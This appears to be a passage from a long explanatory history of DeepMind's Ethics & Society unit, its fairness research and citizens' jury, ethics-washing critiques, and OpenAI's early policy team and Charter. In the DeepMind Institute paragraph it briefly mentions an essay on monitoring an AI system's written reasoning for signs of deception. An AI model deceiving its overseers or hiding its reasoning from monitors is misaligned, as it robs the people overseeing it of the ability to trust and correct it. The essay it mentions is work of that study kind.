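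Suleyman, the unit's main supporter among the founders, was by then losing influence. He had built DeepMind Health into a 100-person unit, according to Fortune (2019), and stopped running it day-to-day after Google took over the Streams team. On 5 December 2019 he announced that he was joining Google to work on the "opportunities & impacts of applied AI technologies". The Next Web took this to be a policy job and noted disputed reports from earlier that year that he had been placed on leave. He later left Google to become a partner at the investment firm Greylock. Silicon UK's *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Departs For Investment Firm* reported that he had struggled during his tenure to make Google use DeepMind's AI ethically, and that staff had complained his management style was aggressive.

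The effect of his departure on the unit is hard to measure. The work continued, apparently in two parts. He had promised "a very meaningful team" and a lot of money for outside research, but after 2019 he was no longer there to argue for either.

Harding led one of them. Her biography at Jesus College, Cambridge gives her DeepMind title as Global Head of Policy and Partnerships and calls Policy and Partnerships "a research and engagement unit she founded". It describes the unit's purpose in almost the same words as the October 2017 announcement. This suggests that her part of Ethics & Society became the policy and partnerships team. She was also treasurer of the Partnership on AI, and then went to Cambridge on secondment to study how governments had dealt with earlier technologies.

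The other part kept the old name for a time. Social Science Research Council's *William Isaac* lists him as a staff research scientist on "DeepMind's Ethics and Society Team", a more senior grade than the podcast gave him. An undated job advert, DeepMind's *Bioethicist, Ethics and Society*, says the team worked with projects across the organisation to consider the later consequences of their research. The bioethicist would write ethical guidelines with the life sciences teams. Another advert, DeepMind's *Ethics Research Scientist*, says the ethics researchers support "training and review processes" as well as publishing papers.

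Reporters in 2017 saw ethics staff working in parallel with DeepMind's projects. If these adverts are accurate, the staff had since moved to working on those projects, as Suleyman had said he wanted. They helped with reviews, though neither advert suggests that they made the decisions.

By September 2022 DeepMind's leaders were presenting ethical assessment as part of the company's ordinary business. In *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release*, Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues (2022) said DeepMind had to rigorously evaluate the ethical implications of its research and its uses. They were discussing the release of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and their framework was a set of company-wide operating principles.

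The unit no longer exists under its original name, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *DeepMind Ethics & Society group* (2022), which gives no closure date. This is weak evidence because it is a volunteer-style directory entry and gets the founding year wrong. The safest conclusion is that DeepMind divided the unit's work among other teams at some point after 2019 without announcing it publicly.

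### Who does this work now

Google DeepMind, formed when DeepMind merged with Google Brain, has separate bodies to review its projects. Belias (2024) described two of them in the September 2024 slides *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI*. The Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, and advises the teams involved. The AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, works with the Responsibility and Safety Council on extreme risks from more powerful future systems.

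The first council judges DeepMind's own projects, a task that Ethics & Society was never given. Belias did not say whether the council can stop a project. She named no outside members, and one of DeepMind's founders leads the second council. Belias's title, Head of Product Policy & Partnerships, is close to Harding's, which suggests that policy work still has its own team.

This system has since been criticised over both safety and military work. In 2025 sixty members of parliament signed a letter expressing concern that DeepMind had failed to honour international safety commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new 'Philosopher' role*. DeepMind had long cited its public pledges against lethal autonomous weapons, and Belias repeated them in 2024. TurnTrout, a researcher who resigned in 2026 over sales of AI to the military,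 wrote in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that the company had broken its founding promise by selling without restrictions on killer robots or mass surveillance, and that leading figures in AI ethics had stayed silent. That is one person's account, but Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) also reported a bruising internal fight over defence contracts.

On 5 August 2026, Google and Hassabis announced that he would become DeepMind's chairman and that Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, would take charge. The two councils that Belias described may therefore have changed since 2024.

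DeepMind has kept hiring for ethics research. In April 2026 Henry Shevlin, of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, announced that he was joining DeepMind with the job title "Philosopher". He would work on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for AGI while keeping his Cambridge post, according to Ta Nea's *Η Google DeepMind προσέλαβε φιλόσοφο για να διερευνήσει τη συνείδηση των μηχανών* (2026). The Leverhulme Centre was one of the unit's partners in 2017.

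The nearest thing to a public successor is the DeepMind Institute, which opened on 16 September 2026. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, described it as a forum for researchers from Google, DeepMind and elsewhere. The first essays on its website include one by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan on monitoring an AI system's written reasoning for signs of deception, one by Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas comparing eleven economic policies, and one by Stephen Cave on what kind of society people should want. The economic essay would have fitted the second of the 2017 themes, and the deception essay the fourth. But AGI, which Suleyman had left to the ethics board, is now the main subject, and none of the first five titles mentions bias or fairness.

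Legg, Hassabis and Manyika wrote the essay introducing the institute. Manyika had been one of the six unpaid Fellows in 2017, and in spring 2022 he still listed himself as a DeepMind research fellow in *Getting AI Right* (Manyika 2022). He is now a senior vice president of Google and Alphabet, according to Noema's *James Manyika*.

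## What DeepMind Ethics and Society published and paid for

When DeepMind launched Ethics & Society in October 2017, it said the unit would start publishing research in early 2018. Legassick and Harding also promised to fund research by outsiders. The outsiders' work is easier to trace because it names the unit. DeepMind's own papers list their authors' affiliation only as "DeepMind", so identifying the unit's papers requires some inference.

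### What had appeared by December 2019

The earliest publication that clearly carries the unit's name came from a partner, the RSA (the Royal Society for the encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce), a British charity that works on social questions. In a 2018 report on involving the public in decisions about AI, the RSA thanked "DeepMind's Ethics & Society programme" for its support. DeepMind's own papers on fairness came out formally a year later, according to the reference list in *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Oneto and Chiappa, 2020).

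| Kind | Date | Output |
|---|---|---|
| In-house papers | 2019 | Silvia Chiappa, "Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness" |
| In-house papers | 2019 | Chiappa and William Isaac, on fairness and causal diagrams |
| Funded outside work | 2018 | RSA report on public engagement with AI |
| Funded outside work | October 2019 | RSA final report on its citizens' jury |
| Events with the public | May, June and October 2018 | Sessions of the citizens' jury |
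| Events with the public | November 2018 and February 2019 | RSA workshops on face recognition by the police |

This list is probably incomplete, and people may have read some of the fairness work in 2018, since computer scientists tend to circulate drafts long before formal publication. Even so, the record is modest for a unit that hoped to have 25 staff within a year.

Chiappa and Isaac both appear to have worked in the unit. It is less clear whether the philosopher Iason Gabriel did. His best-known paper, which appeared in January 2020, just after the period in the table, gives his affiliation as DeepMind. He thanked Legassick, Isaac, Chiappa and four of the unit's six Fellows for their comments, so he was at least close to the unit.

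### The citizens' jury

DeepMind paid for a jury of ordinary people organised by the RSA. In 2018 the RSA asked the jury, "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems?" The RSA meant computer systems that make decisions about people or help someone else make them, for instance by calculating a credit rating. In *The ethics of ceding more power to machines* (2018), the RSA argued that governments and companies should not settle such questions alone. The RSA also wrote the main account of the jury, *Democratising decisions about technology*.

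A recruitment agency found 29 jurors across England and Wales, half of them women. According to the RSA, at least a fifth had to come from ethnic minorities and at least a fifth had to have a disability. The agency also looked for a balance of positive, negative and neutral feelings about technology. The jurors met for a weekend in May, a day in June and a day in October, and anyone who attended throughout received £355 plus expenses.

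The jurors first considered how they made decisions themselves, and some admitted that they went by instinct. They then questioned 24 expert witnesses. They also tried Siri and read a chapter of Harry Potter written with a predictive keyboard. Some became less afraid of AI when they saw how hard it was to get even one narrow task right.

The jurors' opinions depended heavily on who would use the system. An employment lawyer told them about software that scores job applicants' voices and facial expressions in video interviews. They doubted the science behind it, and one asked whether a mostly white and male company would end up favouring white men. But they liked the idea of software that helped decide pay rises. One woman, who believed her employer was discriminating against her because of her age, preferred it to her managers.

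They were most enthusiastic about the NHS, which they already trusted. InnerEye, a program that marks out anatomy on scans to help doctors find tumours, impressed them. They were more cautious about an imaginary program that would predict whether a patient would benefit from a treatment, and wanted a human to deliver that kind of news in person. They also worried that insurers might one day use their health records against them.

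Jurors were less receptive to police use of AI. Durham's force used a program called HART to help choose which arrested people to offer a four-month contract instead of prosecution. It estimated the risk of reoffending from 34 variables, including postcode, and was 62 per cent accurate. Jurors questioned the use of postcodes and the program's accuracy. They liked face recognition even less, because they feared a racist institution would use it in a racist way. The RSA thought a jury resembling the whole population could give too little weight to minority experience, so it discussed face recognition separately with over 20 young people, mainly men from ethnic minorities.

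The jurors accepted automated systems as an aid to human decisions, under these conditions:

- **Design.** Developers should train the system on unbiased, anonymous data and collect no more than they need.
- **Creation.** Laws should say who must test and monitor the system, and independent outsiders should audit it.
- **Use.** People should know when an organisation is using such a system, get an explanation of its decision and be able to appeal. Trained staff should be free to disagree with it.

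Most companies could agree to these demands in principle, but the demand for explanations went beyond the law. The jurors had heard that European data protection rules gave a right to an explanation only when no person took part in the decision. They wanted the law to require explanations from automated decision systems more generally, most of which only advise a person.

The RSA kept editorial control and chose the witnesses with the help of an advisory board. It said DeepMind had commissioned the jury but had no part in devising or running it. RSA staff summarised each session, the jurors approved or corrected the summary at the next one, and the final report drew on these summaries rather than on conclusions written by the jurors. The RSA acknowledged that this gave its staff some influence, and suggested that future juries might keep their own records.

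The jury's effect is less clear. The RSA had said that decision-makers would respond publicly, but its report does not record a promise from DeepMind or any other company to meet the jurors' conditions. The jury's purpose was also somewhat ambiguous. In an accompanying YouGov survey of 2,074 adults, 60 per cent opposed automated decisions in recruitment and criminal justice, and the RSA told the press that public engagement could "improve these numbers significantly". That treats opposition as a problem to reduce, although a jury is supposed to be free to agree with the opponents.

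### The other partners

Quartz counted nine partnerships with research institutions at the launch. The RSA named three of DeepMind's other partners: the AI Now Institute at New York University, which studies the social effects of AI; the Digital Ethics Lab at the Oxford Internet Institute; and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. A Royal Society adviser, Jess Montgomery, helped explain machine learning to the RSA's jurors.

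DeepMind does not appear to have published how much it gave any of these partners or on what terms. The unit had reserved the right to keep such amounts secret. For the jury, the only public sums are the fees for its 29 jurors, which totalled at most £10,295. Without the figures, readers cannot tell whether a grant covered a twentieth of an institute's budget or half, and a donor who covers half has much more influence.

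Google has disclosed more about some later gifts. Gosselink's *Launching the Digital Futures Project to support responsible AI* announced a $20 million fund for think tanks and universities. ITPro's *Google and the University of Cambridge deal looks to pioneer responsible AI* reported that Google also gave an "unrestricted" grant to a Cambridge centre for human-inspired AI. The recipient of an unrestricted grant can choose its own projects, but it may still be careful if it hopes for another grant.

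### Fair and unfair paths

The jurors had asked for unbiased data, but Chiappa and Isaac (2019) showed in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* that "unbiased" is hard to define. Many definitions of fairness compare a program's results for different groups, such as men and women. Chiappa and Isaac argued that one must first ask how the differences in the data arose.

They used causal Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable's probability depends on the variables that point to it. In their main example, an applicant's gender can affect college admission in two ways. The college may treat women worse than men with the same qualifications who apply to the same department. Women may also apply more often to departments that reject more people.

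The direct path from gender to admission is unfair, but the path through the choice of department is debatable. A college could say it is not responsible for what people choose to study. However, one might call that whole path unfair if society has discouraged women from applying to the other departments. The college would also be at fault if it cut admissions to certain departments because women preferred them.

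An invented example shows what depends on this. Suppose a college admits everyone who scores at least 60. *A* is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, *Q* is a mark for qualifications, and *D* measures how competitive the chosen department is. Leaving out chance variation:

*D* = 4 + 2*A*

score = *Q* − 3*D* − 5*A*

Women apply to departments that are 2 points more competitive, and each point lowers an applicant's score by 3 marks, so the path through the department lowers women's scores by 2 × 3 = 6 marks. The direct path lowers them by another 5. A woman therefore scores 11 marks lower than an equally qualified man.

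A woman with a qualification mark of 73 scores 73 − 18 − 5 = 50, and the college rejects her. The way to check whether it treated her unfairly is to recalculate her score as if she were a man, but only along the unfair paths. If only the direct path is unfair, her score rises to 55 and she is still rejected. If the path through the department is unfair too, *D* falls from 6 to 4, her score rises to 61, and she should have got in. The college's data are the same in both cases, so whether she should have got in depends on a moral judgement about why women choose the departments they do. Chiappa and Isaac warned that a dataset alone might not settle that question.

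They then applied the idea to COMPAS, a program used in Broward County, Florida, to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that it wrongly rated 44.9 per cent of black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, against 23.5 per cent of white ones. The program's maker, Equivant, answered that a given rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were correct, and other researchers showed that a program generally cannot have equal error rates for two groups and also give its ratings the same meaning for both when the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ. In Broward County, those rates were 52 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones.

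Chiappa and Isaac thought this debate had given too little attention to arrest and conviction records. Courts use these records because they cannot observe reoffending directly. But the police patrol some neighbourhoods, often poor and non-white ones, much more than others, so race affects the records along an unfair path. A program that predicted the records perfectly would pass both ProPublica's test and Equivant's but still reproduce all of the unfairness.

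Hiding race or gender from the program may not help either. If a music school's entrance test marks women down but its final test is fair, a program that predicts final marks from entrance marks alone will underrate women. A program that is also given each student's gender can correct for the bias. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (2022), which cited Chiappa and Isaac, examined this kind of problem, where a program introduces unfairness that was not in the outcome it predicts.

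The method's weakness is that someone has to draw the diagram. Chiappa and Isaac conceded that they had not dealt with how to choose a realistic one or estimate its probabilities. A college and its critics could easily draw different diagrams of the same admissions data, though they would then know which arrow they disagreed about.

### Whose values should AI follow?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) considered moral disagreement more broadly. He doubted that engineers could first work out how to make a system follow values reliably and then load in any values they liked. Many systems learn by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, which resembles utilitarianism, the theory that people should produce the greatest total happiness. It is harder to build in a right that nobody may violate, even to do more good, so the choice of method may limit the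 choice of values.

Even if a system learns values by watching people, someone must still choose which people it watches, and what those people do is not necessarily right. Gabriel therefore compared six things that an AI system could follow.

| Goal | What the system does | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What its user tells it to do | Literal obedience can be disastrous, as it was for King Midas |
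| Expressed intentions | What its user means | The user may be misinformed or mean harm |
| Revealed preferences | What its user's behaviour suggests he or she prefers | People choose things that harm them or others, and deprived people may learn to want little |
| Informed preferences | What its user would want if rational and well informed | A rational, well-informed person can still want something cruel |
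| Interests | What is objectively best for its user | Stealing may be in someone's interest |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | People disagree about morality |

Gabriel favoured values, in the form of principles that can combine the other goals. For example, a principle might let users direct a system freely unless this would harm someone else. He thought it better to look for principles that people can accept for different reasons than to try to discover the true moral theory and program it in. Drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, he argued that reasonable people would go on disagreeing even if somebody found the true theory, so building one doctrine into a powerful technology would impose it on everyone else.

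One candidate was human rights, which have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. The right to protection from violence has wide support but gives an AI system little guidance about what to do, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support.

Gabriel also considered Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing who they will be or what they will believe. He thought people in this position would want AI to be safe, might want to keep some control over it, and might insist that it bring the greatest benefit to the worst off.

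The remaining option was to combine people's actual opinions, by adding them up or by voting. The economist Kenneth Arrow and his successors have shown that every rule for combining individual rankings violates some mild condition that a reasonable rule should meet. Voting also requires first deciding who votes. Gabriel still thought that a democratic process could make principles legitimate, because people would have endorsed them. The RSA's jury was a small experiment in this kind of democratic discussion, though it had no binding power.

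A critic could reply that Gabriel's approach does not avoid moral controversy, because it starts from the conviction that people are free and equal, which many societies have denied. He would probably accept this, since he wanted to limit domination and did not claim to be neutral about it. The larger gap is a practical one, because he did not say who should organise the process or what would oblige a company to follow the result.

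In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) returned to the problem of groups, observing that most technical discussion was still about one person with one system. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) drew on their work and gave examples of systems in policing, health care and mortgage lending that were already out of line with human values.

### Ethics washing and the tobacco comparison

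"Ethics washing" is the charge that companies pay for ethics research to look responsible and keep regulators away while carrying on as before. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), by Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Toronto and Moustafa Abdalla of Harvard Medical School, made the case by comparing large technology companies with cigarette makers. Its list of companies included Google and OpenAI.

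In 1954 the tobacco companies promised, in more than 400 American newspapers, to cooperate with public health experts. They set up a body to fund independent scientists, and by 1986 it claimed to have spent over $130 million on nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the research was good, but most of the money went to subjects other than the health effects of smoking, and the people in charge refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. In a 1990 court case, a jury saw a list of the universities and medical schools that had taken the grants.

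Abdalla and Abdalla looked for similar patterns in AI. Between 2015 and 2019, all but one of the ethics or fairness workshops at NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, had an organiser with present or recent ties to a large technology company. The organisers of the exception included the heads of AI at big banks. Google had also sponsored the main academic conference on fairness in all three years they checked. These figures show that the companies were present, but not that they changed anyone's conclusions.

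Abdalla and Abdalla called their analogy with tobacco companies imperfect. They did not claim that technology companies meant to corrupt research, since the tobacco companies' motives had come out only through lawsuits. They argued that money distorts research whatever the donor intends, because scientists have reason to avoid offending their funders. They pointed out that Google itself had dismissed a critical group's research because Oracle, another technology company, funded it.

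Abdalla and Abdalla's argument does not depend on bad intentions, so replying that the people involved are sincere does not answer it. In *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move*, Diane Coyle, one of the unit's Fellows, said of Google's ownership that "you can be too cynical about it". She thought more companies should follow DeepMind's example.

Safeguards are a better answer. The RSA named its funder, kept editorial control and had outside advisers, and academic papers go through peer review. Abdalla and Abdalla replied that medicine had peer review too, and nobody thought it made tobacco money harmless. They preferred to cut most financial ties between companies and the researchers who study them. That would remove the conflict of interest, but somebody else would have to pay for projects like the jury, and company researchers would lose the early access to new systems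 that Suleyman wanted them to have.

The unit's known work does not closely fit the tobacco pattern. Chiappa and Isaac wrote directly about how AI can harm people, whereas the cigarette makers paid scientists to direct their research away from smoking. Gabriel noted that companies had written the largest share of the ethics codes in one survey, and treated this as a problem for finding principles that everyone could accept.

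The choice of subjects is more awkward for DeepMind, because none of this work examined how DeepMind or Google behaved. Chiappa and Isaac criticised the use of a program that another company had made for American courts. The jurors discussed employers, hospitals and the police. To show how a health project can lose public trust, the RSA used care.data, an abandoned NHS scheme for sharing patient data. It did not mention the Royal Free records, although DeepMind was paying for the jury.

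There are innocent explanations. COMPAS was already the standard example in fairness research, and care.data was a national scheme. A few publications are also too small a sample to show a pattern. But Abdalla and Abdalla were most concerned about influence over which questions researchers ask, and such influence would produce a similar set of publications. The best evidence would be the proposals DeepMind turned down and the drafts it did not publish.

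## How OpenAI's policy team grew from one post

OpenAI's policy team began with one man, who also handled communications, and the others joined him over the next three years. DeepMind, by contrast, launched its ethics unit publicly with two heads and six outside Fellows. Most of the evidence about OpenAI's team comes from the company, members of the team, and emails made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

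### From a journalist to a research team

Jack Clark was a technology reporter who covered cloud networks and computer systems for *The Register*, then joined Bloomberg in August 2014 to write about companies such as Oracle and Dell, and later about Google and AI, according to Roush (2016), in *Ex-Bloomberg reporter joins artificial intelligence company*. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre where he was later a fellow, describes him as formerly the world's only neural network reporter. (Neural networks are the learning programs behind most modern AI.) His editor recalled in Entrepreneur trying to talk him out of leaving.

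In its *Team update August*, OpenAI introduced Clark as Strategy and Communications Director, who would help with "community outreach, policy, communications, and strategy". Policy was one of his four duties, and at least two of the others were closer to public affairs. The same update introduced Dario Amodei, who had just published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with colleagues. OpenAI therefore hired its first known policy employee and one of its leading safety researchers at about the same time.

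Clark still had the same title in April 2018, but he focused on AI policy and strategy, according to his biography for the U.S. House of Representatives. He had joined a task force on AI and national security at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. By February 2019 he was policy director and had colleagues on the policy team.

| Person | Background | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
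| Jack Clark | Technology journalism | From August 2016 |
| Page Hedley | Law | Dates unclear, probably before 2019 |
| Miles Brundage | Science and technology policy | From 2018 |
| Amanda Askell | Philosophy | By February 2019 |
| Irene Solaiman | Public policy | By November 2019 |
| Gretchen Krueger | Policy research | By November 2019 |
| Gillian Hadfield | Law and economics | Outside adviser by 2019 |

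Hedley's time at OpenAI is the hardest to date. The Org's *Page Hedley*, a profile in a directory of company staff, lists a post as Policy and Ethics Advisor at OpenAI but gives no dates. Hedley had a law degree from Cornell and had worked as an attorney at Williams & Connolly. The profile also lists a fellowship at CSET, which opened in 2019. If the fellowship came after the OpenAI post, Hedley was probably one of Clark's first colleagues in policy.

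Brundage had the most experience in AI policy research. He worked at the US Department of Energy from 2010 to 2012, began a doctorate at Arizona State University on the human and social side of science and technology, and became a research fellow at Oxford in 2016, according to The Org's *Miles Brundage*. He joined OpenAI in 2018, a year before finishing his doctorate. He and Clark had already helped write the February 2018 report on malicious uses of AI.

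Askell had a doctorate in philosophy from New York University. Solaiman had studied public policy at Harvard, where she also held a student fellowship on the ethics and governance of AI, according to *Irene Solaiman*, her profile on the OECD's AI policy site. She and Krueger co-wrote OpenAI's November 2019 report on GPT-2. Hadfield advised OpenAI while remaining a law professor at the University of Toronto.

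In March 2019 Altman sent Musk a draft of the post announcing OpenAI LP, a new company that could take money from investors. The draft, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, said OpenAI's roughly 100 staff were divided into capabilities, safety and policy, although only a handful are known to have worked on policy.

### A translator and two researchers

*Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, a joint interview published in February 2019 by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, covers how the three shared the work. Clark called himself a translator. He spent perhaps half his time talking to people, mostly explaining technical trends to policymakers, including ideas from outside OpenAI. Brundage and Askell produced the research, though they sometimes met policymakers too.

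Clark contrasted this with the usual way a technology company deals with government. The company sends someone who knows politics, such as a lobbyist or a former politician. That person does not understand where the technology is going and depends on an engineer at head office, who knows the product but does not understand how laws get made. Clark found that officials planned four or five years ahead but rarely met anyone who could give them a coherent technical account of those years, as he could.

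Brundage gave an example of what the researchers contributed. Anyone who has a trained AI system can easily copy it, and the system can work much faster than a person. A laboratory deciding whether to release a program that writes text therefore has to consider how much it could write as well as how well. Brundage also said that people exaggerated the difference between short-term and long-term concerns about AI, and admitted that he had once helped spread the distinction. Both involved the same laboratories and possibly the same remedies, such as better connections between the laboratories.

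Clark wanted to talk to a wider range of people than many AI researchers would have liked, including the armed forces. He thought these researchers were treating militaries as an adversary, and that this could go badly wrong if the United States and China later built swarms of autonomous drones without safety features that researchers could have suggested. He accepted that talking to militaries might also give away dangerous information.

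The arrangement's obvious weakness was that Clark, as the translator, chose what to translate. He had come to policy through communications and still explained OpenAI's decisions to reporters, so officials could not easily separate his forecasts from OpenAI's interest in seeming important. But OpenAI had less to lobby for than most companies because it had almost nothing to sell. In the March 2019 draft, it still described itself as "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products".

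### What Clark asked Congress to do

Clark testified to the House of Representatives' Subcommittee on Information Technology on 18 April 2018. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018) covered ethical norms, the workforce, and the measurement of AI.

He began with norms, meaning shared expectations about how people develop and use AI. His main example was DeepFakes, software that had appeared the year before and could put a celebrity's face on an actor in a pornographic film. He wrote that there was no indication that it had directly harmed anyone. This understated the harm, since the celebrities had not agreed to appear in the films. He also predicted, correctly, that people would use the same technique on politicians.

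Clark doubted that governments could control AI the way they control other dual-use technology. The methods that find tumours in X-rays can also help track or target people. These methods are software that runs on ordinary computers, and developers all over the world are working on them. He wanted developers to think twice before releasing anything that others could easily put to harmful use, and to look at their work as an attacker would.

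His evidence that norms could work came from research on bias. When researchers exposed biased AI systems, the companies running them usually made substantive changes, "without the need for hard laws". The comparison is limited, because a company that runs a biased system has a reputation to lose and can fix the system after someone complains. If an anonymous developer releases a dangerous program, others can copy it, and public criticism will not remove the copies.

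He also gave two competing reasons for norms. He thought they could become templates for law, which would make later regulation easier, and he hoped they would spare the government from regulating in reaction to events. The first reason would appeal to people who wanted rules for AI companies, and the second to the companies.

On the workforce, Clark reported that the University of California at Berkeley received 474 applications for doctorates in AI in 2011 and admitted 13 students. By 2018 it was receiving 2,229 applications and admitting 46 students. Admissions had more than tripled, but an applicant's chance of getting in had fallen from 2.7 to 2.1 per cent. Meanwhile, companies were hiring academics away from the universities that had to teach these students.

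He asked for more funded doctoral places, including for foreigners, and for the government to give the money directly to strong universities, so that professors would not spend their time applying for grants. He also wanted more retraining for workers, though he admitted that nobody knew how many would need it. The forecasts he cited hardly agreed even on the scale:

| Forecaster | Jobs lost | Jobs created |
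|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, by 2020 | 7 million | 2 million |
| Gartner | 1.8 million | 2.3 million |
| McKinsey, by 2030 | 400 to 800 million | 555 to 890 million |

Such disagreement supported his third request, for better measurement. Clark was already helping to produce the AI Index, a project within Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI that collects data on the field's progress. The Index's 2017 report found that the share of American jobs on the job site Indeed requiring AI skills had grown 4.5-fold since 2013. Clark had also learned from the Index how much information was missing. Makers of self-driving cars kept their performance figures secret, robotics had no standard tests, and there was little information on where governments and companies were using AI.

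Clark suggested that Congress give one agency the main responsibility for measuring AI, perhaps the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which already set some technical standards. He also raised the possibility of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had written more than 700 reports for Congress between 1972 and 1995. He thought its unbiased advice would help again. He told the subcommittee that the best way to understand a subject correctly was to learn about it oneself, however well-meaning the witnesses were.

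Some of this suited OpenAI, because an AI laboratory gains from a larger supply of trained researchers and would usually prefer norms to laws. The proposals on measurement are harder to explain as lobbying, since a government with its own experts would have depended less on people like Clark and been better able to check what companies told it.

Clark returned to Congress twice in June 2019. On 13 June he appeared before the House Intelligence Committee at a hearing on deepfakes and other manipulated media, a subject he had warned about the year before. Later that month he testified to the House Science Committee on the "Societal and Ethical Implications" of AI. OpenAI had since built GPT-2, which could write convincing text, so he now represented an organisation that made synthetic media as well as worrying about it.

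### The promises in the Charter

Clark attached OpenAI's Charter, published earlier that month, to his 2018 testimony. He hoped other companies would also publicly commit themselves to standards. In the Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It said its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and that it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve this. The Charter then set out four groups of commitments.

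**Broadly distributed benefits.** OpenAI promised to use any influence it had over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that would harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put someone else's interests first, such as a trustee's duty to a child who will inherit. Humanity can't sue OpenAI the way the child can sue a trustee who steals, so the promise depended on OpenAI's directors and on the state officials who supervise charities.

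OpenAI added that it expected to need substantial resources and would try to minimise conflicts of interest among staff and stakeholders. On 25 March 2018 Shivon Zilis, who advised OpenAI and worked with Musk, had already told Musk that Altman was considering offering four or five large companies an investment with returns capped at 50 times what they put in. When OpenAI announced its first round in March 2019, the cap was 100 times, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion before further profits went to the nonprofit. The cap limited the conflict of interest, but it was high enough that investors would still have cared a great deal about profit.

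On long-term safety, OpenAI promised that if another "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

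The reasoning is sound, within limits. Suppose two laboratories are a few months apart and each needs six more months for safety tests. Each may skip the tests for fear that the other will finish first. If the one behind stops competing and lends its staff to the leader, the leader has time to run the tests.

OpenAI did not say who would judge whether the conditions had been met, so it would have to decide for itself whether a competitor was safe and how close it was to building AGI, when competitors have good reasons to hide their progress. The promise would also not apply to a competitor that OpenAI considered reckless, which is when the temptation to race would be greatest. In 2018 the leading competitor was DeepMind, which Google owned. Musk had wanted OpenAI to be a counterweight to Google, and it is hard to imagine him agreeing to help Google build AGI. There is no public record of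 OpenAI invoking the clause.

In the March 2019 draft, OpenAI repeated to investors that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if this meant "reduced or zero payouts" to them.

Under the heading of technical leadership, OpenAI said that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Clark's work gives this some support, since officials listened to him partly because his laboratory was building the systems he described. But a laboratory that keeps up with the leaders also gives them a reason to hurry, which adds to the race that OpenAI had warned about one paragraph earlier. OpenAI did not say how it would weigh one aim against the other, so its staff could cite the commitments to justify either building a larger system or waiting.

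**Cooperative orientation.** OpenAI promised to work with other research and policy institutions and to provide public goods. In 2018 that meant publishing most of its research, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

This was a clear change from the openness the founders had promised in 2015. Willison (2026), a software developer who compared the mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings, found that the 2018 version also dropped the sentence about sharing plans openly. When OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 ten months after the Charter, it could point to the Charter as advance notice.

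### Who wrote it, and how much it counted

OpenAI did not name an author for the Charter. It said the document reflected a strategy it had refined over two years, with feedback from many people inside and outside the organisation. The emails show that on 2 April 2018 Altman sent a nearly finished draft to Musk, who had left the board in February, and asked for his thoughts before publication the following week. Musk replied "Sounds fine" 51 minutes later.

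That does not show that Altman wrote the Charter, since a chief spokesman may circulate a text that others have written. Clark's role in writing it is also unclear. He presented it to Congress, and its passage on publishing resembles the advice he gave developers in the same testimony, but neither fact shows that he drafted it.

OpenAI made one significant change to the draft before publishing it. The draft defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable "creative work". OpenAI removed "creative", which raised the bar because a system would also have to do routine and perhaps physical jobs.

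A definition of AGI can be worth a lot of money. For years, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. Willison traced the clause through OpenAI's public statements, using the Charter's definition of AGI, and concluded that the clause appeared to have ended on 27 April 2026.

The Charter also gained some legal force in 2019. According to the March draft, everyone who invested in or worked for OpenAI LP signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole financial stake. The nonprofit's board was to control the company, and only members without a stake could vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. The policy team had no such vote, but its members could quote the Charter in an argument, as anyone at OpenAI could, and some apparently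 did so often. The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) said the Charter had assumed a "quasi-religious quality". The article summarised a report by the journalist Karen Hao, who spent three days at the office and found a gap between what OpenAI said in public and how it worked in private.

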